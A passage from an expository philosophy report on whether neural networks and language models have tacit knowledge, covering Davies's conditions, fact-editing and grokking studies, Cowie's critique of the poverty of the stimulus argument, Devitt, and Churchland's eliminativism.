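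Wright accepts that such evidence would be highly significant, but he doubts that it favours a theory about what words mean. A theorist could keep the list of 100 sentences and add purely causal claims, such as that a single brain state is involved in understanding all ten sentences containing *a*. That would capture everything about learning and loss without saying that any state concerns what *a* stands for. Evans has shown how to find out that the speaker has a shared state, but the claim that this state means John is a further step.

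He also noticed that the shorter theory has twenty-one statements, but Evans needs only twenty states. A speaker who has the states for a and F is already disposed to understand them in combination, so no state corresponds to the statement about how names and predicates combine. One could reply that this rule is in the way the other states interact, much as the tape machine's rules were in its wiring. Wright would not mind that answer, since he thinks it a mistake to look for one state per statement. He compares the theorist's task with working out how pigeons find their way home. One first writes a program that would get a pigeon home from what it can sense, and then investigates how the bird's nervous system carries it out. The parts of the nervous system need not correspond one to one to the lines of the program. His proposal avoids the mismatch, but it requires an account of what it is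 for a system to embody a piece of information, which he admits he doesn't have.

### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general account of tacit knowledge, which he applied to neural networks in 1990. From here on, this report uses "tacit knowledge" in his sense, which is stricter than Dennett's. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it meets three conditions.

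1. *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. In the Paris and Berlin network they are words, so it passes.
2. *Causal systematicity.* Where several transitions from input to output follow a common pattern, they must have a common cause inside the system. In Davies's words, there must be a "component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
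3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that this mechanism handles must share some physical property that brings it into play.

Davies uses "syntactic" to mean only that the property is physical and has regular effects, as the shape of a key has on a lock. The second condition is the reason for the third. If one mechanism handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and no others, something about those prompts must trigger it. Mechanisms respond only to physical properties, so the trigger can't be the prompts' meaning as such.

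Davies requires meanings only for the words that are the system's inputs and outputs, which somewhat weakens Wright's objection. Budding sets aside the separate question of whether what Davies calls "knowledge" deserves the name.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representation could meet the third condition. In such a network, the pattern for a word varies with its surroundings. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs a little from the one in "a cup of coffee", and the two patterns need not have any part exactly in common. Davies concluded that nothing can trigger the same mechanism each time, so the network is not causally systematic and has no tacit knowledge of a rule about coffee. At best, it would be roughly true to say that the network follows the rule.

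Davies's condition, which does not consider resemblance between cases, puts a distributed network in the same class as a table that lists each answer separately. This is odd, since a table has no answer for a case it doesn't list, whereas a trained network often handles new cases well, presumably because it treats them like old ones they resemble.

### Closeness instead of identity

Budding therefore weakens the third condition. Language models turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the word a position in a space with many dimensions. Training places words with similar uses near one another. Budding requires only that the model places inputs with similar meanings close together, so that it can recognise them as alike and process them in the same way. The inputs do not have to share an identical property.

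Closeness could be enough. For example, suppose the pattern for "coffee" is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) in one sentence and (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) in another, while the pattern for "tractor" is (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). A unit that switches on whenever the first number is above 0.5, regardless of the others, will respond to both versions of "coffee" and not to "tractor". The unit is a common cause in Davies's sense, although the patterns that trigger it differ.

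A defender of Davies could answer that the two patterns do share a physical property, a first number above 0.5. That seems right, so Budding may be conceding more than necessary. Davies looked for a part that every pattern contains, but the shared property can instead be that every pattern falls within the same region of the space. The problem for Davies is even smaller at the first layer of a typical language model, which gives the word "coffee" the same embedding wherever it occurs and leaves later layers to mix in the context. Paraphrases are harder because phrases such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built" have few words in common, so the model has to bring their representations together through its own processing.

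However, a network could place two prompts close together and still process them differently, for instance if it had memorised each one and a small difference between them was enough to select the right memory. Whether a real model meets the second condition therefore remains open, and finding out requires intervening on the model.

### Editing a fact

Budding's evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores a fact and then to change it. To find the fact, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

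1. The model runs normally, outputs "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. It runs again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that it no longer gives the right answer.
3. It runs with the same noise, but the researchers put one of the recorded activations back in place and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Repeating the third step for every activation shows which ones matter most. Across many prompts, restoring activations in the middle layers helped a lot, particularly at the last word of the subject ("Needle" in this example). The effect was strongest for the feed-forward layers, which process each word's activations separately.

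Meng and colleagues suggested that these layers work as a memory. A pattern standing for the subject goes in as a "key", and a pattern carrying facts about it comes out as a "value". If W is the table of weights in such a layer and k is the key for the Eiffel Tower, the layer's output is Wk. To move the tower to Rome, one needs new weights W′ that turn k into a new value v\*, which makes the model say "Rome". In the simplest version of the method, the new weights give any key j the output

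W′j = Wj + (v\* − Wk)(k·j)/(k·k)

where k·j, the overlap between two keys, is what you get by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results. When j is k itself, the fraction is 1 and the output is v\*, as intended. When j has no overlap with k, the fraction is 0 and nothing changes. When the overlap is partial, some of the change leaks through, so a building whose key is close to the Eiffel Tower's may shift towards Rome as well. The version that Meng and colleagues used also takes account of which keys are common in ordinary text, and disturbs those less.

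If such an edit changes a mechanism behind all the model's answers about where the tower is, then by Davies's second condition the answers to paraphrases should change too, while answers about other buildings should stay the same. Meng and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on about 96 per cent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, such as other sights in Paris, the correct answer stayed ahead of the inserted one in about 75 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent before any edit. Retraining the model on the new sentence also changed its answers to most paraphrases, but the correct answer then stayed ahead on only about 40 per cent of the prompts about similar subjects.

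Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. With perfect causal systematicity, every paraphrase would change and nothing else would. The model came reasonably close, and it did not behave like a network that had memorised each phrasing separately.

Later tests have been less favourable. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then mentioned the museum just before an unrelated prompt. Given "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in", the edited model answered "Rome". Meng and colleagues' test could not have detected this, because its prompts about other subjects did not mention the edited one. The edit had made the word "Louvre" push the model strongly towards saying "Rome" whatever the question was, so the resulting mechanism did not represent the Louvre's location.

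Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits hold up in ordinary use by asking edited models questions and letting them write their own answers. The edits succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests. Much of the gap arose because the usual tests were easy to pass. They fed the model the correct answer piece by piece, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of its answer. The results covered several editing methods, and part of the failure may come from those methods rather than from the way models store facts.

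### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

A more basic problem is that a successful edit may not show where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing had told Meng and colleagues where to make their edits. They found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best, although one would expect the two to match if the fact were stored there. Some layers were better to edit than others whatever the fact, and knowing where tracing had located a particular fact barely improved predictions of how well an edit would work. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing indicated the fact was not stored.

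A change in one layer can alter all of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower even if the original fact is stored elsewhere. The activations for "Eiffel Tower" pass through every layer before the output, and a large enough change at any layer may outweigh what the others contribute. If edits work this way, their spread to paraphrases shows that the prompts all pass through a common point where an edit can change the answer, but not that a common mechanism produced the old answer. The model might have had a dozen separate memories of the tower's location, all of which the edit overrode.

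Budding reports this finding and suggests that a fact may be stored across several layers, some of them redundant. That would be compatible with tacit knowledge, since Davies requires a common cause rather than a single location. But the finding removes much of the support that the editing results seemed to give. Those results were persuasive mainly because the researchers appeared to have found a mechanism and changed it, and they may have changed something else.

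Evans's table suggests that damaging a model would be more revealing than editing it, because an edit, like teaching a speaker a new meaning, can work by adding something without changing what was there before. Suppose researchers could remove whatever produces the answer "Paris" for one phrasing of a question. If the model then failed on all the other phrasings too, but still answered questions about Berlin as before, that would be strong evidence that one mechanism had produced all the "Paris" answers. This is difficult in large models because the same units take part in many tasks, so removing some of them damages other abilities too. Researchers have come much closer in small networks that do a single task.

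### Two ways of adding on a clock

In modular addition, the numbers start again after reaching a fixed size. On a clock the size is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do modular addition with a size of 113. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers to add, and they trained the network on about 30 per cent of them.

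The network soon got all its training sums right but nearly all the others wrong. It stayed that way for thousands of rounds of training, then gradually came to get the rest right too. Its answers to the training sums were the same before and after the change.

By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the final network was doing. It had placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that each number a corresponds to an angle wa, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. It then combined the two positions using identities from school trigonometry, such as

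cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

which gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers. Each possible answer c got a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. The network used several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, and added up the scores.

They also ran a test much like Evans's test for loss. Removing the circular components from the network's output early in training left it able to get its training sums right, but removing them later made it fail even on those. The network had begun with something close to a separate state for each sum and ended with a mechanism shared by all of them. The intervention revealed this change even on the training sums, which the intact network answered correctly at both stages. For this task, at least, it is hard to deny that a trained network can be causally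 systematic.

Networks that get every sum right can still use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two. Some networks used the method just described, which they called the Clock. Others, in which the researchers had fixed how the model combined its two inputs, also placed the numbers on a circle, but then took the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is on the line that runs from 1 through the centre to 7. So is the midpoint of 11 and 3, and so is 1 itself, which is the midpoint of 1 and 1. These pairs all add up to 2 on a clock, and every other pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line. Each answer has its own line, and because the lines cut the circle into slices, the researchers called this method the Pizza.

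The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock does not. The distance of the midpoint from the centre, on a circle of radius 1, is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

which shrinks to nothing when a and b are opposite each other. On the clock face, 10 and 4 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, where all the lines meet, so it gives no clue to the answer. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network has to make up for the weak signal by using further circles. In a Pizza network, therefore, how strongly the output favours the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. In a Clock network it hardly depends on that at all. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, among others, to sort the networks they had trained, and found some that seemed to run both methods side by side.

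These networks resemble the Danish schoolboys. They all give the same answer to any given sum, and two different procedures fit all their answers. None of them can state a procedure, so Quine would not have said that a procedure guides them. Yet only one of the two procedures describes how a given network gets its answers, and researchers can find out which. The demand for a difference in observable dispositions is also met, because the strength of the outputs differs, although a list of answers would not show this. In this case, the middle ground between fitting and guiding, which looked obscure to Quine, is an ordinary fact about causes.

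Part of his worry remains, because someone still has to decide which differences between mechanisms count as differences of rule. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to an old theorem about remainders. For example, 8 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of units in these networks narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The two kinds of network do the same thing at that level of description but different things at the level of circles and midpoints, and both descriptions are true of the weights. If two speakers' brains differed only as a Clock differs from a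 Pizza, a linguist could reasonably credit them with the same grammar or with different ones, depending on how much detail a grammar is supposed to capture.

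## Cowie's objection to implicit knowledge of grammar

Chomsky holds that speakers follow a grammar they cannot state, and that they never learned its most basic principles. He thinks children are born with unconscious knowledge of universal grammar, the principles that all human languages obey. Experience then supplies the vocabulary and determines the points on which languages differ, such as whether a sentence can omit its subject, as it can in Spanish but not in English. This is the best-known form of nativism, the view that learning, above all of language, depends on inborn knowledge or structure specific to what is learned. Empiricists accept that a great deal is inborn, but think it consists of general-purpose learning abilities.

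In *What's Within?*, the philosopher Fiona Cowie (1998) argued that the case for nativism is much weaker than its defenders suppose. She objects to the claim that implicit knowledge of grammar is inborn, and in particular to the most famous argument for that claim, rather than to the idea that speakers have such knowledge.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Suppose a child has heard "Jacob is happy today" and "Is Jacob happy today?", along with many similar pairs. Cowie, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* (2008), gives two rules that would fit them all:

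- *Linear rule:* move the first "is" in the sentence to the front.
- *Structural rule:* move the first "is" after the subject to the front.

The rules produce different questions when the subject itself contains an "is", as in "The girl who is in the jumping castle is Kayley's daughter." The structural rule gives "Is the girl who is in the jumping castle Kayley's daughter?" The linear rule gives "Is the girl who in the jumping castle is Kayley's daughter?", which English speakers reject.

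Chomsky thinks the linear rule is simpler. Anyone who can count along a row of words can apply it, whereas the structural rule requires grouping words into phrases. An unprejudiced learner should therefore try the linear rule first. To discover the mistake, the child would need to hear a question with an extra "is" inside its subject. Chomsky claims, in a passage quoted by Dupre in *Innateness and Language*, that a person may go through much of life without meeting relevant evidence. Yet English speakers all end up with the structural rule. Chomsky concludes that children never seriously consider the linear one, because they are born knowing that grammatical rules apply to the structure of a sentence, not to the order of its words.

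This is one instance of the poverty of the stimulus argument. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, give its general form:

1. Indefinitely many sets of principles fit what children hear.
2. The correct set is often no simpler or more natural than the others.
3. The data needed to choose between them are often unavailable to a child.
4. So a child with only general-purpose learning abilities could not reliably arrive at the correct grammar.
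5. Children do reliably arrive at it.
6. So children do not learn language with general-purpose abilities alone.

The conclusion is negative and leaves open what else children have. Much of Cowie's case depends on how many answers to that question are possible.

### What Cowie accepts and what she rejects

Cowie breaks Chomsky's position into five theses.

- *Representationalism:* explaining how people know and learn a language requires inner states with content.
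- *Biological boundedness:* human biology limits the thoughts about language that people can have.
- *Domain specificity:* to learn a language, a learner's thoughts about it must be constrained by principles that apply only to language.
- *Innateness:* the constraints on the learner's thoughts are inborn.
- *Universal grammar:* the constraints are the ones that Chomsky's theory describes.

The positions she compares differ over the last three, as Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Review of What's Within*, explain.

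| Position | Domain specificity | Innateness | Universal grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnamian empiricism | No | Yes | No |
| Enlightened empiricism | Yes | No | No |
| Weak nativism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chomskyan nativism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Putnamian empiricist, named after the philosopher Hilary Putnam, thinks learners have inborn constraints that are useful for all sorts of learning. An enlightened empiricist thinks learners need constraints specific to language but acquire them as they learn. Cowie argued that the poverty of the stimulus does not rule out either view. She still ended her book by tentatively endorsing weak nativism because of other evidence, such as disorders that seem to affect only language and the difficulty of learning a first language late.

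None of the four positions is defined by a denial of representationalism, and Cowie's later writings don't deny it either. In her *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, "Innateness and Language", she credits Chomsky with demolishing the behaviourist theory of B. F. Skinner, who treated mastery of a language as a set of trained responses. She says Skinner's first big mistake was to overlook speakers' knowledge of linguistic rules. In the notes to the entry, she assumes that competence in a language involves "syntactic knowledge of some kind" and notes that the philosopher Michael Devitt disagrees. She leaves open whether this knowledge is a representation, as a belief is, and if so, whether it is explicit or tacit. She rejects the inference from the difficulty of learning a grammar to the claim that children are born knowing its principles.

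Cowie's view of what is inborn did change. In *What Do Babies Know About Language?*, a magazine article written after the book, she calls herself a "nonnativist, or empiricist" and holds that nothing inborn is specific to learning language. Her encyclopedia entry is a little more cautious, rejecting inborn representations of universal grammar but allowing that natural selection has probably adapted many of the processes involved for use in language.

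One reason for the change was a closer look at the disorders. About half the members of a large English family, known as the KE family, have severe trouble with speech and grammar. In the early 1990s the linguist Myrna Gopnik suggested that they had a faulty gene for grammar. Geneticists later identified the gene, FOXP2, and Cowie points out that it also affects the control of movement in other mammals. The affected relatives have difficulty with mouth movements unrelated to speech, and their non-verbal IQ is 18 or 19 points lower than that of the rest of the family. Their disorder is therefore poor evidence for an inborn faculty of grammar, though this removes only one of the reasons for weak nativism.

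### What children hear, and a mistake they rarely make

Cowie's simplest objection to the question example is that Chomsky never checked what children hear. Others did, with mixed results. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found plenty of questions of the critical kind, but in sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, which are poor evidence of what young children hear. Geoffrey Sampson searched a sample of recorded British conversation and found no well-formed ones. Adults who seemed to be attempting such a question always got it wrong, and often gave up and added "isn't she?" to a statement instead. Sampson's finding supports Chomsky's claim about what children hear, but it also raises the possibility that people learn this construction years later, from reading.

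Nativists have two replies. Dupre notes that finding the evidence in some children's surroundings does not defeat the argument, which succeeds if even one child learns the rule without that evidence. Laurence and Margolis add that a child who heard the critical questions could still conclude that speakers may move whichever "is" they like, and would be unlikely to hear anything that contradicts this.

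Cowie wrote in 2008 that, to her knowledge, nobody had tested children's command of the rule, but Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had published such a test in 1987. They asked thirty children, aged three to nearly six, to put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll. An experimenter would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy," and the child had to turn this into a question. The children made many errors, often adding an extra "is", as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" But none made the error that the linear rule predicts, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

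This is good evidence that children of that age do not use the linear rule, but the reason is less clear. The wrong question contains the sequence "who watching", which English-speaking children hardly ever hear, so a child who avoided unfamiliar sequences would avoid the error too. In 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine ran similar experiments and found that children do occasionally make the error. They also found that the doubled "is" depended on which word sequences were common in English, as expected of a learner that relies partly on such statistics.

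The philosopher John Collins thinks this dispute about recordings misses the point. He reads the argument as starting from a contrast between the child's initial state, which is general enough for any human language, and the very specific knowledge the child ends up with. The question rule is only a small sample of that knowledge. Collins is right that nativists never rested their case on one construction. But step 3 of the argument is a claim about data, and if it failed for one construction after another, there would be little left to explain.

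Laurence and Margolis try to convey the size of the learner's problem with English auxiliaries, words such as "could", "have" and "is" when they accompany another verb. There are 23, which can be arranged in 23!, or about 2.6 × 10²², orders. Only 99 combinations of auxiliaries are grammatical. The psychologist Karin Stromswold examined 66,000 utterances with auxiliaries from fourteen children and found none of the errors one would expect if they confused auxiliaries with ordinary verbs, such as "Does she could go?" The absence of errors is more impressive than the huge number of orders, because a learner who kept close to the combinations already heard would try only a tiny fraction of the rest. Laurence and Margolis acknowledge that the number counts possible orders of words, not sets of principles.

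### Unlearning, and the concept of a curry

Another version of the argument concerns mistakes that children seem unable to correct by hearing more speech. A child who says both "broke" and "breaked" has a grammar that allows too much. Every correct sentence the child hears fits this grammar, so none shows that it is wrong, and parents do not give children lists of what they can't say. Linguists call this the logical problem of language acquisition. Nativists infer that inborn knowledge must keep children from adopting rules that allow too much, at least where they would never recover from the mistake.

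Dupre gives a more telling example than "breaked". A speaker can turn "Selim will sell his car" into the question "What will Selim sell?", but cannot turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell and his bike?" English speakers all know that the second question is wrong, though it would be a natural extension of questions they have heard. Languages everywhere seem to have restrictions of this kind.

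Cowie's main objection is that the same argument would show that people have an inborn faculty for learning what a curry is, which is absurd. Nobody gives children a list of things that are not curries, just as nobody gives them a list of ungrammatical sentences. A child who thought that Irish stew was a kind of curry would find every real curry consistent with this belief, yet people still learn what a curry is. In *The logical problem of language acquisition*, Cowie (1997) concluded that the argument adds nothing to the case for nativism, although she still found nativism compelling at the time.

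Her positive suggestion is that correct sentences can count against a rule without contradicting it. Bayes' theorem shows how. Suppose one grammar allows both "broke" and "breaked" and treats them as equally likely, while a stricter one allows only "broke". Whenever an adult says "broke", the looser grammar had given that word a probability of ½ and the stricter one had given it a probability of 1. After n such remarks, the odds in favour of the stricter grammar have grown by a factor of

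1 / (½)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

so ten remarks multiply them by 1,024. A form that never turns up where one would expect it is evidence that the language doesn't have it.

Children also get more feedback than the argument assumes. In a 1984 study that Cowie cites, parents of two-year-olds repeated about 21 per cent of their children's ungrammatical sentences, with corrections, but only 12 per cent of the grammatical ones. Even babies can pick up statistical patterns. Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of continuous nonsense speech made up of three-syllable "words" such as "bidaku". Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable, while the last syllable of a word was equally likely to lead to any of three. Afterwards the babies could tell the words from sequences that spanned a word boundary.

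Laurence and Margolis answer that curries and grammars are not parallel cases. Learning tasks differ in how much evidence is available, how hard the pattern is to find and what other abilities the learner can use. This is surely true, but it concedes part of Cowie's point. If the difficulty of the pattern matters, then a lack of correction does not by itself show that anything is inborn, and nativists have to argue separately that grammar is unusually difficult. They might do so by pointing to the restriction on "and". A learner using Bayes' theorem can come to favour a stricter grammar only if it is already considering that grammar, and it is not obvious why a child would think of treating phrases joined by "and" as a special case.

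Laurence and Margolis have a better reply, based on Cowie's concession that the logical problem shows children need some help specific to language. She denies only that this help must be inborn. If it isn't, children have to learn it. But any constraint good enough to guide a child through all the possible grammars would itself be complicated, and if general-purpose learning can't find the grammar, it is hard to see how it could find the constraint. Fodor, who published a long reply to Cowie in 2001, would go further. He held that learners can only test hypotheses they can already represent. If so, a child could not learn a principle about phrases without first being able to think about phrases.

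This is the most serious objection to enlightened empiricism, but it assumes that a child has to acquire the guide all at once. A learner might instead sort words into classes by the words that appear around them, then notice which sequences of classes behave as units, and only then look for rules about those units. Each step would narrow the search for the next one. It is hard to judge by reasoning alone whether this would work, but people can build such learners and test how much they learn.

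### Learners built without a grammar

In 2001 the computational linguist Alexander Clark described a program that attempted the middle step. Its input was 12 million words of British text, each labelled as a noun, a verb and so on. The program collected short sequences of these labels and grouped those that occurred in similar surroundings. "The cat" and "a neighbour", for instance, can both come before a verb. Many sequences that are not phrases also share surroundings, so the program kept only groups in which the label just before a sequence carried enough information about the label just after it. It then built a grammar from the remaining groups, selecting for the shortest combined description of the grammar and the text.

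The program had no principles of universal grammar, yet many of the units it found were real English phrases. On a standard test it recovered about a third of the phrases that human annotators had marked. This is some evidence that a learner can acquire part of Cowie's "help specific to language", since the structural rule for questions depends on phrases. But the program was given words already labeled as nouns, verbs and so on, which helped it considerably. Laurence and Margolis had stressed that children hear speech without such labels.

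Large language models need no such labels and rarely make grammatical mistakes, but they do need an enormous amount of text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, a child hears between two and seven million words a year, so at most about 70 million by the age of ten. Recent models train on tens of trillions of words and pieces of words, which is hundreds of thousands of times as much. Their success shows that English grammar can be learned from text, but the poverty of the stimulus argument was about children, and the models don't show that grammar can be learned from as little language as children get.

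Researchers have therefore turned to smaller models. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits its entrants to 10 or 100 million words. Using so little text also makes it practical to remove particular sentences and retrain a model without them. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained without these phrases still scored them higher than scrambled versions, apparently because they had learned from related phrases such as "a few days". A nativist who had claimed that children need either direct examples or inborn knowledge would have been wrong about this construction.

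Tests of Chomsky's own example have gone less well for empiricists. In 2020 Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained several kinds of network to form questions, using only examples that fit both the linear and the structural rule. The networks showed no general bias toward structural rules unless the researchers had built tree-like structure into them. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on more natural data, nearly ten million words of recorded speech from adults to children. These networks learned the statistics of the speech well, but the questions they formed agreed more with the linear rule than with the structural one, as Chomsky had said an unprejudiced learner's would.

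More recent results are less one-sided. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on between 10 and 50 million words and tested them on questions, on restrictions like the one on "and", and on other constructions from the nativist literature. The models showed some sign of having learned all of these, even without direct examples, but they learned them less firmly than children do and needed more text. Giving the models three kinds of bias inspired by human cognition improved their grammar in general but not their results on these constructions.

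Parents' special way of talking to children does not seem to explain how children learn grammar. Francesca Padovani and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia, in English, French and German, and the Wikipedia models usually did better on tests of grammar. Dupre cites supporting evidence from anthropology. Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea do not treat infants as conversation partners, and their children learn to talk without any apparent delay.

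These experiments count against the strongest form of nativism, which holds that no learner without inborn grammatical principles could acquire such constructions from the amount of language a child encounters. They count much less against weak nativism, because a model that succeeds shows one way to learn the constructions, and children might use another. The models also may not start out neutral. Engineers designed transformers to process language, and in particular to connect words that are far apart, which may unintentionally favour structural rules. Inborn knowledge of grammar could explain the remaining gap in efficiency, but so could the fact that children can see what people are talking about, follow their intentions and get answers when they speak.

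McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) showed what an inborn advantage might look like. They trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, chosen so that its weights would come to favour the kinds of pattern that grammars contain. Starting from these weights, the network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, and it did somewhat better on English than the same network with random starting weights. If children's brains start in a comparable state, nativists are right that learners have a head start specific to language. But no principle of grammar is written in those starting weights, which only make some things easier for the network to learn than others.

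### Devitt: rules that nobody represents

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Devitt argues that linguists have confused the study of a language with the study of what goes on in its speakers' heads. A theory of horseshoes describes what a blacksmith makes, not how the blacksmith thinks, even though a good blacksmith's products will conform to it. Similarly, a grammar describes sentences. A speaker must have some inner process that produces sentences of the right kind, but this process may do so without representing the grammar's rules, and Devitt thinks there is no good evidence that it represents them. He and Kim Sterelny had argued along these lines in the 1980s, treating competence in a language as a skill. In their terms, a system can embody a rule by being built to work in accordance with it.

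They apply the same reasoning to what is inborn. Even if children cannot consider the linear rule, it doesn't follow that they are born knowing a principle that forbids it. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but nobody explains this by saying that babies know which wavelengths to ignore.

Devitt and Cowie therefore disagree with Chomsky about different things. Cowie takes for granted that speakers know a grammar and asks where the knowledge came from. Devitt doubts that they know one at all, so he can accept that the structure behind their skill is largely inborn. The network with a head start would fit his view, because it has something like an inborn bias towards grammar and nobody needs to say that it knows anything before training.

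Many nativists concede this point to Devitt. Fodor thought that what is inborn is knowledge in the full sense, with propositional attitudes about which languages are possible. Dupre reports that most recent discussions, including work by Collins and by the linguist Norbert Hornstein, assume only limits on how a language system can develop, and these limits need not represent anything. Chomsky means much less by "represent" than most philosophers do. If nativism requires only such limits, it survives Devitt's objection, though the child no longer resembles a little scientist who already knows part of the answer.

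A defender of representation can also concede that speakers don't represent the rules of grammar but maintain that they represent the structure of sentences, as Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to do. To ask whether the girl in the jumping castle is Kayley's daughter, a speaker has to treat "the girl in the jumping castle" as a unit. Nothing in the sound marks those words as a unit, so some inner state has to. This seems right, and it claims less than saying that speakers represent the rule for forming questions. Devitt can reply that the inner state might be organised into the same units as the sentence without being about the sentence's structure. Evidence about how children learn will not decide between these descriptions, since both allow for the same inner organisation.

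Researchers can look for that organisation directly in trained networks. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is nearer. BERT, a transformer from 2018, gets nearly all such cases right. Researchers can train a probe to identify from a network's activations whether the subject is singular or plural, then alter the activations to reverse the probe's answer and see whether the network switches from "are" to "is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites successful interventions of this kind as evidence that the activations help cause the network's choice of verb and don't merely correlate with a grammatical property. This is stronger evidence than correct output alone, and in favourable cases it could establish tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

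It would not establish that the network has the same grammar as a person, and Dupre doubts that it does. The text a model learns from reflects people's beliefs, intentions and memory limits as well as their grammar, and the most compact way of capturing all of this may not separate out the rules that linguists describe. The poverty of the stimulus argument is about what speakers know, so a network that produced perfect questions by some other method would not show how a child could learn the method people use.

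How much this reply protects nativism depends on whether speakers represent a grammar, the question Devitt raised. If they represent a particular grammar, a network is a counterexample only if it learns that same grammar, and no experiment has shown that one does. If they only have a skill whose products conform to the grammar, a child has less to learn, and a network with the same skill comes much closer to refuting the argument. Cowie made the general point in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the less we take a speaker's final state to contain, the less we have to explain about how the speaker reached it.

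## Churchland's case against beliefs and for vector representation

While Devitt doubted that speakers represent the rules of their language, Paul Churchland (1981) argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that everyday talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a radically false theory. He argued that a finished neuroscience will replace this theory and have no place for the states it describes.

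Churchland's eliminativism concerns only belief and the other propositional attitudes. He still holds that brains represent things. In his later work, a brain's representation at a given moment is a pattern of activation, which he treats as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The brain's lasting knowledge is in the strengths of its connections. His wife and collaborator, Patricia Churchland, holds much the same view. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), she and Terrence Sejnowski take it for granted that brains represent and compute, and deny only that they do so with symbolic expressions and logical inferences. Someone who accepts the whole case against belief can therefore still hold that the Paris and Berlin network represents the Eiffel Tower.

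The 1981 argument has four premises:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" and "desire" are among its theoretical terms.
2. It explains little of mental life and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks.
3. It fits badly with neuroscience and the neighbouring sciences.
4. When better theories have replaced theories like that, people have concluded that the things the old theories described never existed.

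Churchland concluded from this that folk psychology is "quite probably" false and that the elimination of beliefs is a serious possibility, but he did not think it proved that there are no beliefs.

### Whether folk psychology is a theory

Churchland's main reason for the first premise is that explaining and predicting what people do requires laws, at least rough ones, and that the laws of folk psychology have the same form as those of physics. He sets pairs like this side by side:

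- If x has a mass of m and a net force of f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.
- If x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion and distraction, x believes that q.

The law of belief holds for all propositions p and q and uses a relation between propositions, entailment, just as the law of motion holds for all numbers m and f and uses a relation between numbers, division. Churchland adds that the comparison solves the old puzzle of how anyone can know that other people have minds. We accept that they do because the hypothesis explains their behaviour better than its rivals.

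Daniel Dennett and others object that the law of belief describes how a rational person ought to think. We blame the person who believes both premises and rejects the conclusion, whereas we would blame the law if a stone failed to accelerate at f/m. Churchland answers that the gas law also relies on arithmetic, yet nobody calls it a norm. He adds that we admire only some of the patterns that folk psychology describes. For example, folk psychology also predicts that people will be shattered to learn that their dearest wish will not come true, and this reaction is not especially rational. This shows that folk psychology is at least partly descriptive, and the premise requires only that.

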